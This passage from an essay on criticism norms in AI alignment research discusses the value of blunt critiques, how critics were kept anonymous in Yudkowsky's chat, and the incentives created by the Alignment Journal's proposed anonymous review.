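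Another invitee asked for "devastating critiques" of a plan to use AI only for narrow tasks in which people understand each action before they approve it. Yudkowsky replied that an AI weak enough for people to check in this way would be too weak to save the world. The reply was blunt, but it showed the invitee what to fix, and the invitee could refute it by naming a task that people can check and that would be enough. The "vast desert" remark was also blunt, but nobody could refute it this way or use it to fix a paper, because it did not specify which papers were fake, which were pointless and which were merely predictable.

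Bensinger argued that researchers should feel free to say their whole field is in a bad state, and thought that social pressure against saying so was one reason many sciences are unhealthy. He was more cautious about harsh, unsolicited remarks on one person's research. This protects individuals, but it leaves people freest to make criticisms that no particular author can answer. Bensinger also liked the idea of Yudkowsky commenting on specific research directions, which would do more to get proposals corrected.

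The main argument against bluntness is that it drives people away. Shimi said that MIRI's attitude had repelled many machine-learning researchers for years. During the dispute, people also wrote to him saying they felt Yudkowsky had dismissed their results without comment. These reports are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because people who write to someone after a public complaint are likely to share it. Better evidence would be hard to get from the forum, since researchers who avoid it do not post their reasons there.

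Harsh general criticism may also discourage authors from showing the critic early drafts, which are the easiest to change, because they expect a dismissal. Mild criticism is a problem if the author cannot tell whether "you might want to say more about this step" means that the step is unclear or that the whole argument fails.

### Should critics be anonymous?

Yudkowsky's chat made everyone else anonymous by default, even to him and MIRI, and he told the invitees that he wanted to hear what they actually thought. Some disagreed with him directly. One said he underestimated the value of solving small problems, since that is how people solve big ones. He replied that they probably disagreed about how much time was left and how hard alignment was. He did not know who the person was, so he could not have based his reply on their reputation.

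Nearly all the invitees are anonymous and appear under the same label, so readers cannot tell whether ten objections in the transcript came from ten people or from one. They also cannot tell whether an objector has ever worked on the subject.

AI-Plans.com hid critics' names only from the judges of its contest. The Alignment Journal has proposed hiding reviewers' names, and keeping the whole discussion confidential, until it accepts a paper. It would then publish the names by default. Its organisers think confidential discussion is more honest and protects reviewers, especially junior ones, from professional reprisals. They also think public review makes both sides more combative and defensive. They offer no data for this. The November dispute fits their description, but Wentworth and Lorell accepted a public counterexample to their resampling theorem with little resistance.

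The organisers also acknowledge that anonymous reviewers can write lazy reports without consequences, and that readers cannot examine the dispute for themselves. Editors would moderate discussions and close them once they were no longer worth the time. This should limit hostility, but it also lets editors end an argument that an author finds inconvenient.

Publishing reviewers' names only when a paper is accepted creates an odd incentive, because reviewers have the least protection when their objections fail to persuade the editor. Suppose a junior reviewer finds a serious problem in a senior researcher's paper. If the editor agrees and rejects the paper, the reviewer stays anonymous. If the editor accepts it anyway, the reviewer's name may appear beside it, and the author may guess who objected. A reviewer whose bad objection gets a good paper rejected also stays anonymous, and the organisers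 acknowledge that this could happen without anyone finding out.

How much readers lose when a reviewer is anonymous depends on the objection. Gillen and Harwood's code would have refuted the resampling theorem even if nobody had known who wrote it, because Wentworth and Lorell could run it. But if a reviewer says a plan is unlikely to work on much more capable AI, readers have little to check, so it helps to know who the reviewer is and how often they have been right.
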